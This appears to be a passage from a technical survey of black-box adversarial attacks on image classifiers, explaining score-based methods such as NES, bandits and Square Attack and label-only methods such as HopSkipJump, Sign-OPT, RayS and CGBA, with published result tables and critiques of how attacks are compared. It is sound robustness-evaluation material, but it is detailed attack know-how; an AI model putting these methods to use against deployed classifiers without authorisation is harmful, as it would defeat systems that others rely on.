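An attacker who sees class scores can compute the attack loss of any image, but each evaluation uses one query and gives no gradient. Probabilities are almost as useful as logits, because log p_s − log p_y equals the logit margin z_s − z_y unless rounding has turned one of the probabilities into 0. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only attacks. Comparisons often allow 10,000 queries per image, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as failed if the correct class still has the highest score when the attack reaches its query limit. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) divides the attacks into those that estimate the gradient from queries and then proceed much like PGD, and those that try random changes and keep the ones that help.

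### Estimating the gradient

Changing one value at a time, the simplest method from the first section, is called the finite-difference method. With a small change h it gives

gradient entry i ≈ (L(x + h e_i) − L(x)) / h

Here e_i is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. A full estimate takes one query for the unchanged image and one for each value, or 3,073 queries for a 32 by 32 colour image and 150,529 for a 224 by 224 one. Measuring on both sides of x is more accurate but takes 6,144 and 301,056 queries. With 10,000 queries and the one-sided estimate, an attacker could take three gradient steps on a CIFAR-10 image but could not complete one on an ImageNet image.

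A cheaper estimate changes all values at once along a random direction u and measures the slope in that direction. The attack repeats this for q directions and averages the results:

estimate = average of (L(x + h u) − L(x − h u)) / (2h) × u

Natural evolution strategies (NES) draw each entry of the direction u from a normal distribution, while simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) usually sets each entry to +1 or −1 at random. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4) and SPSA draws the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The slopes along them are 7 and −1, and multiplying each direction by its slope gives (7, 7) and (−1, 1). These average to the true gradient, (3, 4), but the estimate depends on the draw, and drawing (1, 1) twice would have given (7, 7).

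For real images, q is far smaller than the number of values, so the estimate is rough. With 50 directions, or 100 queries, the cosine of the angle between the NES estimate and the true gradient is about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Measuring 50 single values would give a similarly aligned estimate with half the queries, but an L∞ step based on it would change only those 50 values. The NES step changes every value and gets the sign right slightly more often than wrong, and under L∞ these small advantages add up across the image.

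The bandit attack by Ilyas and colleagues saves queries by using two priors, or assumptions about the gradient. One is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, so the attack can use the same entry of u for a whole tile. With tiles of 4 by 4 pixels, an ImageNet image has 9,408 unknown entries instead of 150,528. If the gradient were constant within each tile, the cosine with 50 directions would rise from 0.02 to 0.07.

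The other assumption is that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. The attack therefore keeps a running estimate v and corrects it with just two queries per step. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, write the correction as

v ← v + β × (L(x + h(v + ζu)) − L(x + h(v − ζu))) / (hζ) × u

where β sets the size of the correction and ζ the size of the random exploration around v. For small h the fraction is about twice the slope along u, so each step adds a one-direction estimate to v. The image then moves by the sign of v and the attack projects it back into the ball. NES throws its estimate away after each step, whereas v pools the queries of all earlier steps. The price is that old contributions can mislead the search once the image has moved to a place with a different gradient.

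### Square Attack step by step

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do without a gradient estimate. Their attack tries to shrink the gap z_y − z_s between the correct class and the strongest wrong class by random search, with one query per attempt. Under L∞ it works like this:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image. In each stripe, every colour channel changes by +ε or −ε at random.
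2. Take the current side length from a schedule and choose a random position for a square of that size.
3. Inside the square, set the perturbation of each colour channel to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per channel. Leave the rest of the image alone.
4. Clip the image to the valid pixel range and query the model.
5. Keep the new image if its gap is smaller than the smallest so far. Otherwise return to the previous image.
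6. Stop if the model misclassifies the image or the queries have run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The schedule starts with squares that cover a fraction p of the pixels. On an image w pixels wide, the side of each square is √(p × w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. For p = 0.05 and w = 32, this is √51.2, or about 7.2, so the first squares are 7 pixels wide and change 147 values. The attack halves p at fixed iterations, much as APGD shortens its steps. With a limit of 10,000 iterations, the squares have the following sides.

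| From iteration | p | Side, 32 by 32 image | Side, 224 by 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 7 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 5 | 35 |
| 50 | 0.0125 | 4 | 25 |
| 200 | 0.00625 | 3 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.0031 | 2 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.0016 | 1 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.0008 | 1 | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.0004 | 1 | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.0002 | 1 | 3 |

As in APGD, the schedule scales with the planned number of iterations. Andriushchenko and colleagues used p = 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.3 for CIFAR-10, which makes the first CIFAR-10 squares 18 pixels wide. The exact value seems to matter little. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack succeeded on all images with every p they tried between 0.0125 and 0.4, and each needed fewer than 140 queries on average.

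The acceptance rule depends on accurate scores. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence that multiplies the logits by a random factor, which leaves the predicted label unchanged. If the defence scales a true gap of 2 to 6 and then leaves a worse gap of 2.4 as it is, the attack accepts a step in the wrong direction. An attacker with full access to the model can remove the factor.

The L2 limit applies to the whole perturbation, so making it larger in one place means making it smaller elsewhere. The L2 version chooses two square windows, removes the perturbation from the second and enlarges it in the first. If the perturbation has length 0.3 in the first window and 0.4 in the second, emptying the second allows a length of 0.5 in the first, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². The new pattern in the first window combines the existing perturbation there with two adjacent patches of opposite sign.

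### Why the edge of the ball and squares help

For a linear classifier, the best L∞ perturbation moves every value by the full ε. Square Attack therefore considers only changes of +ε and −ε for each value. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack and found that 70.43% of the L∞ changes were exactly +ε or −ε. The restriction is a good approximation, but it can miss adversarial examples that need smaller changes to some values.

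Squares are used because the first layer of a convolutional network passes small filters over the image, and a filter's output can change most when every pixel it covers has changed. With a 3 by 3 filter and an update of 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete filter positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, a 2 by 18 strip contains none, and scattered pixels rarely contain any.

Using one sign per colour channel helps for the same reason as tiles do in the bandit attack. If the gradient is equal at all 49 pixels of a square, changes with the same sign add up to 49 units of effect, while independent random signs mostly cancel and leave between 5 and 6 on average. (The 49 units may of course point the wrong way, in which case the attack rejects the change.)

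Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices separately on a ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05. Every variant fooled the classifier on every image. Changing randomly scattered pixels took an average of 401 queries with independent signs and 339 with one sign per channel. Changing squares took 153 with independent signs and 73 with one sign per channel. The striped start saved fewer queries on average, lowering the mean from 91 with a uniformly random start to 73, but it also lowered the median from 26 to 11.

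### The ImageNet results of 2019 and how they count failures

On 1,000 ImageNet images and three undefended networks, the same paper compared Square Attack with earlier attacks, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The L∞ limit of 0.05 is more than three times today's usual 4/255. Each cell lists the results for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, in that order.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
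|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6%, 98.6%, 98.0% | 957, 727, 394 | 218, 136, 36 |
| DFO, continuous | 99.2%, 100%, 99.9% | 630, 270, 219 | 259, 143, 107 |
| DFO, discrete | 97.7%, 98.8%, 99.5% | 424, 417, 211 | 20, 20, 2 |
| SignHunter | 99.0%, 99.9%, 99.7% | 471, 129, 95 | 95, 39, 43 |
| Square Attack | 99.7%, 100%, 100% | 197, 73, 31 | 24, 11, 1 |

DFO uses evolutionary algorithms, and SignHunter flips the signs of progressively smaller blocks of the perturbation. Square Attack has a median of 1 query on VGG-16 because its initial striped perturbation was enough for at least half of the images it successfully attacked. On Inception v3, the discrete version of DFO has a slightly lower median than Square Attack but more than twice the mean, because a few difficult images take up most of its queries.

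These means and medians include only the images on which each attack succeeded, so an attack that fails on every difficult image can look efficient. Under L2 with ε = 5, this reversed the order by query count of Square Attack and SimBA, an attack that tries small steps along a fixed set of directions. The table shows their results on Inception v3. The last row is recalculated from the published rates, with each failed image counted as 10,000 queries.

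| Measure | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 64.5% | 92.9% |
| Mean queries, each attack's own successes | 651 | 1,100 |
| Mean queries, images that SimBA, Square Attack and bandits all broke | 647 | 352 |
| Mean queries, all images, failures count as 10,000 | about 3,970 | about 1,730 |

SimBA needs almost twice as many queries on the same images, although its mean was far lower in the first comparison. Comparing the attacks on shared images is fair to both but leaves out the difficult images. Counting each failure as if it had used the full query limit includes those images, but the mean then depends on the limit. Raising the limit to 20,000 would add 3,550 queries to SimBA's mean if it broke no more images. The median over all attacked images, with failures ranked last, does not depend on the limit as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of them.

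Unequal perturbation limits can also distort a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) claims that its attack needs far fewer queries on ImageNet than competing attacks, but its largest L∞ change slightly exceeds the limit set for them. It also lists Square Attack at 401 queries on ResNet-50, while the original Square Attack paper reports 73 under L∞.

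### Taking directions from a substitute model

Most of the recent work on saving queries uses a substitute model to choose better proposals, because its gradients can be computed without querying the target. GreedyPixel uses the substitute only to decide which pixels to try first. It sums the absolute gradient of the substitute's logit margin over each pixel's three colour channels and sorts the pixels by this sum. For each pixel in turn, it queries the target with all eight combinations of +ε and −ε across the channels and keeps the best one if it shrinks the gap. A poor substitute can waste queries, but it can't make the attack accept a change that widens the gap.

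One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, eight for each of its 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet it would take 401,408, so the limit of 20,000 that Wang and colleagues set covers only 2,500 pixels, 5% of the image. At an L∞ limit of 4/255, GreedyPixel accordingly succeeded more often on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 100% of the images with a mean of 1,997 queries. MCG, which trains a generator of adversarial examples beforehand, reached 99.5% with a mean of 745. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0% of the images with a mean of 13,152 queries. GFCS, an older attack that combines substitute gradients with queries, reached 42.2% with a mean of 12,217.

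These mean query counts appear to include failed images, each counted at about the query limit. If so, GreedyPixel used about 8,600 queries per success on ImageNet and GFCS used about 1,600. In that case, GFCS uses fewer queries on the images it can break, but GreedyPixel breaks more images.

Wang and colleagues argue that searches over larger blocks, such as Square Attack, can't reach the best pixel-by-pixel perturbation even with unlimited queries. That is doubtful for CIFAR-10, where Square Attack's squares eventually shrink to single pixels. They also claim that after one pass, no change to a single pixel can improve the result. But changing a later pixel can alter which setting is best for an earlier one, so only a full pass with no accepted changes would establish the claim. They didn't run Square Attack in their black-box comparison.

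Other attacks use substitutes to reduce the size of the search. BASES attacks a weighted group of substitutes and uses queries only to adjust the weights, so with ten substitutes it searches over ten numbers. TREMBA trains a generator on substitutes and searches over the generator's short input code. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested both attacks at 4/255 on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, with success rates of 89.56% for TREMBA and 81.08% for BASES. Both rates are well above GreedyPixel's 60.0%, though the test images, substitutes and query limits differed.

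Several other attacks need a generative model. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes AdvFlow, which runs NES on the internal code of a pretrained image generator, and DifAttack, which trains a network to separate an image's adversarial features from its visible ones and then changes only the adversarial features. These attacks save queries partly by moving work into training, which a query count leaves out. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that training substitutes takes a lot of resources, and instead improves the search itself by using regions that follow the content of the image. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) had already implemented 29 query-based attacks for comparison in *BlackboxBench*.

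### What changes on adversarially trained models

Djilani and colleagues also ran TREMBA, BASES and Square Attack on adversarially trained ImageNet models, using 5,000 images and an L∞ limit of 4/255. The table gives the attack success rates. The first three models in it have standard adversarial training, and the last two add more data augmentation and pretraining.

| Model | AutoAttack, white-box | Square Attack | TREMBA | BASES |
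|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% | 2.36% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 3.56% | 2.83% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.22% | 2.35% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.47% | 1.16% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% |

TREMBA and BASES lost nearly all of their success on these models, and quadrupling their query limits on the ResNet-50 left it far below its original level. Their substitutes were all ordinary networks, so they searched among perturbations that fool ordinary networks. Square Attack doesn't use substitutes and did best of the three on every model, but it found only 33% to 41% as many adversarial examples as AutoAttack. A tester who used Square Attack alone on the ResNet-50 would miss more than half of the known errors.

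With robust substitutes, BASES's success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, higher than Square Attack's 8.65%. One of these substitutes was Swin-B, a smaller model of the same type with the same kind of defence, and an attacker may not have such a close match. On the undefended ResNet-50, the robust substitutes lowered BASES's success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust would have to try both kinds of substitute.

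Results differ for defences that mask gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, at an L∞ limit of 16/255. One run of PGD reduced robust accuracy to 27.0%. The bandit attack reduced it to 27.7%, as one would expect if estimated gradients are as misleading there as exact ones. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 7.2%, and PGD with 100 restarts to 1.7%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack alongside its white-box attacks because Square Attack can make progress without gradients.

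### Attacks without a norm ball

Some attacks that often succeed with few queries search a much larger set of images. When Wang and colleagues removed the L∞ limit, GreedyPixel's success rate on the ImageNet ResNet-50 rose from 60.0% to 99.9%, and its mean number of queries fell from 13,152 to 980. Without the limit, the attack changed few pixels but could change each one by any amount.

Unrestricted attacks drop the norm limit and only try to keep the image natural. Many use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Chen and colleagues turn the original image into a partly noisy internal code, then remove the noise in five steps. They run a score-based attack on the code before the first step and after each one, using 60 or 120 queries each time, for a maximum of 360 or 720 per image. They limit each change to the code but not the difference between the final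 image and the original.

The best basic version, which estimated the gradient with random directions as NES does, lowered average accuracy on eleven undefended ImageNet models from 89.4% to 12.1% with 720 queries. Average accuracy was 24.1% with Square Attack's rule and 70.8% with SimBA's, so the rules rank differently here than in pixel space. The argument for squares may not apply here, because the attacked model's filters are applied to the decoded image, not the code.

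None of these figures is a robust accuracy at a given ε, so they aren't comparable with Square Attack's results at 4/255. Chen and colleagues check image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which was 57.8 for the original images and 59.6 after the attack. This metric compares the statistics of whole sets of images, so it doesn't test whether each image still shows the same object. This limitation matters most for their stronger version, which lowered accuracy to 6.1% by steering the diffusion model towards the highest-scoring wrong class. They acknowledge that strong steering can introduce features of that class, in which case the new label may be partly right.

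They also attacked four adversarially trained Inception-family models, and the basic version lowered average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%. Those models used an early form of adversarial training with single-step attacks, a much weaker defence than the models tested by Djilani and colleagues had.

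## Black-box search using only the predicted label

An attacker who sees only the predicted label gets useful feedback only near the decision boundary. Elsewhere, the attacker can't use the search rules from the previous section, because two correctly classified versions of an image get the same label even if one is much closer to being misclassified.

A label-only attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as strong noise or a photograph of something else. It then moves this image towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The perturbation is very large at first, and the attacker uses the queries to shrink it, so most of these attacks are minimum-norm attacks.

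### What it costs to find the boundary

A straight line from the original to the misclassified start crosses the boundary somewhere. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries cut the segment into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 parts, so they locate the crossing to about one thousandth of the segment. With a start at an L2 distance of 50, that is an error of about 0.05. (If the label changes several times along the line, the search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest.)

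An attack that uses ten queries per direction can test only 1,000 directions with 10,000 queries. Random directions are also poor candidates. If the boundary is flat, half of them lead away from it and never reach it. Along the others, the distance to the boundary is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between the direction and the shortest path. On CIFAR-10 this cosine is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, which makes the distance about 55 times the shortest one.

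### From a random walk to an estimated direction

Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a random walk along the boundary:

1. Move the current misclassified image a little in a random direction that leaves its distance from the original unchanged.
2. Move it slightly towards the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the new image if the model still misclassifies it, and otherwise go back.

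The attack adjusts the length of both moves based on how often they succeed. It needs a great many queries because it uses almost no information from rejected moves. A rejection shows that a direction leads out of the misclassified region, but the attack still chooses its next move at random.

Each cycle of HopSkipJump starts with a binary search between the misclassified image and the original to find an image on the boundary. The attack then adds many small random vectors to this boundary image, one per query, and averages the vectors after reversing those that didn't cause a misclassification. The average points roughly straight into the misclassified region. The attack takes a step in that direction, shortens the step if the image is no longer misclassified, and starts the next cycle.

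Suppose an image has two values, the original is at (0, 0), and the model misclassifies any image whose second value is at least 1. The nearest misclassified image is then at (0, 1). The search starts at the boundary point (3, 1), which is 3.16 from the original. A step of length 1 straight into the misclassified region reaches (3, 2). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (1.5, 1), at distance 1.80. Another cycle with the same step reaches (0.75, 1), at distance 1.25.

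In practice the direction is only an estimate. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for its quality when the q random directions are perpendicular to each other and the image has d values:

expected squared cosine with the true gradient = (1 + (2/π)(q − 1)) / d

With 200 directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. Knowing the exact slope in each direction would raise it only to 0.26 and 0.04. At the boundary, yes-or-no answers therefore give about 80% of the cosine that exact slopes would. Label-only attacks need many queries mostly because they have to reach the boundary and stay there.

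### Searching over directions

In ray search, the attacker searches over directions from the original image. For each direction θ, f(θ) is the distance to the first misclassified image along the ray, the half-line that starts at the original image and points in that direction. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest f(θ).

OPT estimates the gradient of f from finite differences, like the score-based attacks, but each value of f requires a binary search. With 200 directions per estimate and ten queries per search, one estimate takes 2,000 queries, so 10,000 queries allow at most five estimates. A small change in direction changes the distance only slightly, so ten queries per search may not be enough to measure the difference.

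Sign-OPT replaces the binary search for each direction with a single query. To test whether turning from θ towards u brings the boundary closer, it queries the label at the old distance f(θ) along the new direction. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is no farther away in the new direction, and Sign-OPT counts u as an improvement. It then adds up the directions, each with a sign set by its test result, much as HopSkipJump does. An estimate from 200 directions takes 200 queries, so 10,000 queries allow about 47 estimates with a binary search after each, or fewer once the queries used to choose step lengths are included.

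RayS is an untargeted L∞ attack that does not estimate gradients. Like Square Attack, it considers only perturbations that change every value by the same amount, up or down, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. It starts with all plus signs and flips them in blocks, first halves of the image, then quarters, then eighths. It keeps a flip if the decision boundary is closer in the new direction.

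For example, suppose a linear classifier has a logit gap of 1 and gradient differences of (4, 3, −1, −2) for four input values. With all plus signs, the gap shrinks by 4 per unit, so the boundary is at distance 0.25. Flipping the signs of the first half makes the gap grow, so RayS rejects that flip. Flipping the second half instead makes the gap shrink by 10 per unit, which reduces the distance to 0.1, the smallest possible. If the gradient signs alternated within the blocks, most of each flip's effect would cancel out, and RayS would have to reach much smaller blocks before a flip helped much. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, the smallest blocks RayS can reach in 10,000 queries have about 37 values, even if every flip takes only one query.

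Each accepted flip also needs a new binary search. ADBA, a later version of RayS, saves some of the queries this search takes by testing two flips at the current distance. If both succeed, it shortens the distance until only one still fools the model (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*).

### Using the shape of the boundary

Near a typical image, the decision boundary often curves only slightly. GeoDA treats it as flat, uses labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to it, and moves from the original image in that direction until the label changes. In the two-value example, this leads to (0, 1), the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, a poor estimate with a cosine of 0.20 to the true perpendicular puts the crossing five times as far from the original image as the nearest one.

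CGBA draws a semicircle from the original image to the boundary point it already has, in the plane that contains that point and the estimated perpendicular. It then searches along the arc for a new boundary point by halving the angle. No point on the arc is farther from the original than the old boundary point, so the perturbation can't grow. The arc runs from a correctly classified image to a misclassified one, so it must cross the boundary even if the boundary is curved.

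If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the boundary point in the plane nearest to the original image, because an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. For example, the semicircle from (0, 0) to (3, 1) meets the boundary y = 1 at (0, 1). For a real image, the nearest boundary point overall lies outside the plane, and the search takes many cycles. Suppose the current point is four times as far away as the nearest one, and the estimated perpendicular to the boundary has a cosine of 0.20 with the true perpendicular. One semicircle then reduces the distance to about 3.2 times the minimum.

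Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran CGBA with 30 × √t queries for the estimate in cycle t. At that rate, 10,000 queries last about 60 cycles. At ten queries each, the boundary searches use only 6% of the total.

### Reading a curve of perturbation size against queries

Label-only attacks find smaller perturbations the longer they run, so a reported distance means little without the number of queries used. Suppose five images have distances of 2, 4, 6, 9 and 20 after 1,000 queries and 1, 2, 2.5, 5 and 12 after 5,000. The median falls from 6 to 2.5, and the attack success rate at ε = 3 rises from 20% to 60%. The median is the ε at which the attack succeeds on half of the images. An average distance often can't be calculated from attacks run to measure success rate, because many of them stop as soon as they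 are within ε and leave no final distance.

The table shows the median L2 distances that Khine and colleagues measured when they attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images. LGC is their own attack.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 34.9 | 15.6 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 23.9 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| CGBA | 19.9 | 14.9 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
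| LGC | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The ranking of the three older attacks reverses between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, with CGBA falling from first to last and Sign-OPT rising from last to first. With 10,000 queries and the usual ImageNet perturbation limit of 3, LGC succeeds on more than half of the images, while each of the other three attacks succeeds on fewer than half.

Means can't be converted into success rates in this way, because a few difficult images can raise them substantially. CGBA's mean after 10,000 queries was 9.5, compared with a median of 5.3.

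### Momentum for ray search

Sign-OPT follows each gradient estimate and then discards it. ARS-OPT, the attack by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum in the form that Nesterov devised for ordinary optimisation. It keeps a direction θ and a momentum vector m, and estimates the gradient at a point ahead of θ:

lookahead = (1 − α) θ + α m

A step from this point gives the new θ. The update of m uses the same estimate, multiplied by a factor that makes it correct on average. This factor is about 1,180 for 200 directions and a 224 by 224 image, because the estimate captures only a small part of the true gradient. A second version, PARS-OPT, adds gradient directions from substitute models to the random ones.

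Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the attack, the gap to the smallest distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps. For Sign-OPT they prove only (ln T)/T. The proof assumes that f is smooth and convex, but f depends only on the direction of θ, so it can be convex only if it is constant. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about an actual attack, though it may explain why momentum helps.

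Their experiments test most of the attacks described so far on the same 1,000 ImageNet images and two undefended models. The table gives mean L2 distances. QEBA is HopSkipJump with random directions drawn from a smaller set of patterns. ARS-OPT-S similarly restricts ARS-OPT to 9,408 dimensions.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 |
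|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 10.64 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | 19.12 | not tested |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 7.81 | 11.56 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 7.02 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 |

With momentum alone, ARS-OPT clearly beat Sign-OPT on the Swin transformer but did slightly worse on Inception-v4 from 4,000 queries on. Searching fewer dimensions, as ARS-OPT-S does, made a much larger difference on both models. Even so, QEBA, from 2020, beat ARS-OPT-S on Inception-v4 at every query count up to 10,000 when any wrong class counted as success. On that model, the claim to surpass 13 earlier attacks therefore depends on PARS-OPT, which uses two substitute models. Prior-OPT, an older ray search with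 the same two substitutes, came very close to PARS-OPT on Inception-v4 (3.12) but not on Swin (4.90).

All of these attacks still find perturbations much larger than the smallest one that would work. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached a mean L2 distance of 0.47 on an undefended ImageNet network with the same input size as Inception-v4. The smallest label-only distance in the table is more than six times as large.

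### A better start for a small number of queries

RayS starts its search by brightening the image uniformly, which is rarely a good starting direction. Liu and colleagues measured the distance to a ResNet-50's decision boundary along different starting directions. The average L∞ distance was 0.52 for RayS's direction, 0.36 for Gaussian noise and 0.08 for the direction used by their own attack, DPAttack.

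DPAttack finds its starting direction without querying the classifier. It divides the image into small square blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and measures how strongly each pattern varies from block to block. It then draws random noise that varies in the same way and keeps only the sign of each pixel change. Because natural images vary mostly in coarse patterns, pixels with the same sign form patches.

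The search then flips whole runs of equal signs, because blocks of fixed length would cut through the patches. On ImageNet this reduces about 150,000 signs to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs. The version in the table also tries several block sizes on each image, which takes about 15 queries. The table gives success rates on 200 ImageNet images for an undefended ResNet-50 at an L∞ limit of 0.05.

| Attack | 50 queries | 500 | 5,000 |
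|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 70.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is speed, since its large lead at 50 queries disappears by 5,000. With the limit of 5,000, its successful attacks took 180 queries on average. Square Attack, which uses class scores, needed 73 on a ResNet-50 at the same ε, although on different images. Hiding the scores therefore seems to make an attacker use two to three times as many queries at this limit.

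Liu and colleagues prove that DPAttack's starting point matches the signs of the gradient better than chance, and that its search matches them at least as well on average as a search with fixed blocks. Both results depend on assumptions, such as that the noise pattern resembles the patterns to which the model is sensitive. Even a perfect match would only reproduce the single step of FGSM, so the theorems don't show that the search comes close to the worst perturbation.

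### Searching in the code of an autoencoder

LGC runs the semicircular search of CGBA on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that turns an image into a short code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. LGC changes the code from z₀ to z, decodes both, and adds the difference to the original image:

x + G(z) − G(z₀)

Here G is the decoder. Adding the difference, rather than using the decoded image, removes most of the decoder's blur. Khine and colleagues also claim that it raises the number of dimensions available to the search from k to as many as 2k. But G(z₀) is fixed for any one image, so the set of reachable images is a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs and has at most k dimensions.

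A short code makes early progress fast but may exclude the smallest perturbations. On the ResNet-50, LGC had the smallest median L2 distance at every query count. On an undefended vision transformer, it led after 1,000 queries, with a median of 8.9 against 10.1 for CGBA. After 10,000 queries, CGBA had the smaller median on both the transformer (1.40 against 2.88) and a VGG-16 (1.41 against 2.46). Khine and colleagues argue that LGC's images look better at the same distance, and their measures of visual similarity support this, but visual similarity doesn't count in a test of robustness in an L2 ball.

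### Why targeted attacks cost more

Targeted attacks usually need larger perturbations than untargeted ones, even with a perfect search, because the target class may be much further away than the nearest wrong class. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues on Inception-v4, all but one of the attacks that support targets produced images further from the original after 20,000 targeted queries than after 10,000 untargeted ones. On Swin, four attacks were exceptions, including ARS-OPT and ARS-OPT-S.

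Finding a starting point is also harder when the attack must produce a chosen class, because almost any strong noise causes some error but rarely a particular one. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this for sign directions like those in RayS. They took the signs of the difference between the original and another photograph, then checked whether the chosen class ever appeared along that direction. On ImageNet, it appeared in 0.5% of cases when the other photograph came from an unrelated class and in 10.1% when it came from the chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 21.5% and 38.7%.

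GuidedRay therefore spends queries on finding a usable direction before it refines one:

1. Take a photograph of the chosen class and add noise, rotate it, crop it or change its colours, at random.
2. Subtract the original and keep only the signs.
3. Query one point in this direction, at the same L2 distance from the original as the altered photograph.
4. If the model returns the chosen class, continue with the block flips of RayS. Otherwise go back to step 1.

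This method found an adversarial direction for 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 42.0% of ImageNet images when it used one photograph and up to 10,000 queries. With ten photographs, it found one for 75.1% of ImageNet images. The all-plus start of RayS found none for the ImageNet images.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 at an L∞ limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of 1,000 images within 5,000 queries. Bounce, a recent attack related to HopSkipJump, succeeded on 69.5%, HopSkipJump on 51.8% and RayS on 38.9%. On an ImageNet DenseNet-121, GuidedRay had a success rate of 40.2% and HopSkipJump 35.5%, but the limit was 0.2, almost 13 times the usual 4/255 and large enough for the changes to be plainly visible. GuidedRay reached 77.4% with 30 photographs of the chosen class, but the other attacks had only one.

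For untargeted attacks, the better start makes little difference. At an L∞ limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of the ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, and RayS on 93.4%.

LGC's targeted results need more caution. Khine and colleagues report that its perturbations on the ResNet-50 were six times smaller than those of earlier attacks, with a mean of 12.8 after 10,000 queries. But the factor of six comes from comparing LGC with CGBA, which barely improved on its starting point. HopSkipJump, the best older attack, reached 21.6 in the same test, which is only 1.7 times LGC's mean. LGC also adjusts some of its starting codes by gradient descent on cross-entropy. If it computes that loss on the attacked model, it uses far more than the predicted label.

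Attacks can rank differently in different settings. In the same test, CGBA-H, a variant of CGBA for strongly curved boundaries, was much worse than HopSkipJump at targeted attacks, with a mean of 50.4. In experiments by Xu and colleagues on other models, it was better than HopSkipJump on both.

### Results on adversarially trained models

Khine and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained vision transformer. The table compares median L2 distances after 10,000 queries for this model and the undefended one.

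| Attack | Undefended, untargeted | Defended, untargeted | Undefended, targeted | Defended, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 3.43 | 3.96 | 23.6 | 64.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.75 | 8.71 | 9.4 | 36.1 |
| CGBA | 1.40 | 1.34 | 8.3 | 20.5 |
| CGBA-H | 1.48 | 1.58 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| LGC | 2.88 | 1.66 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

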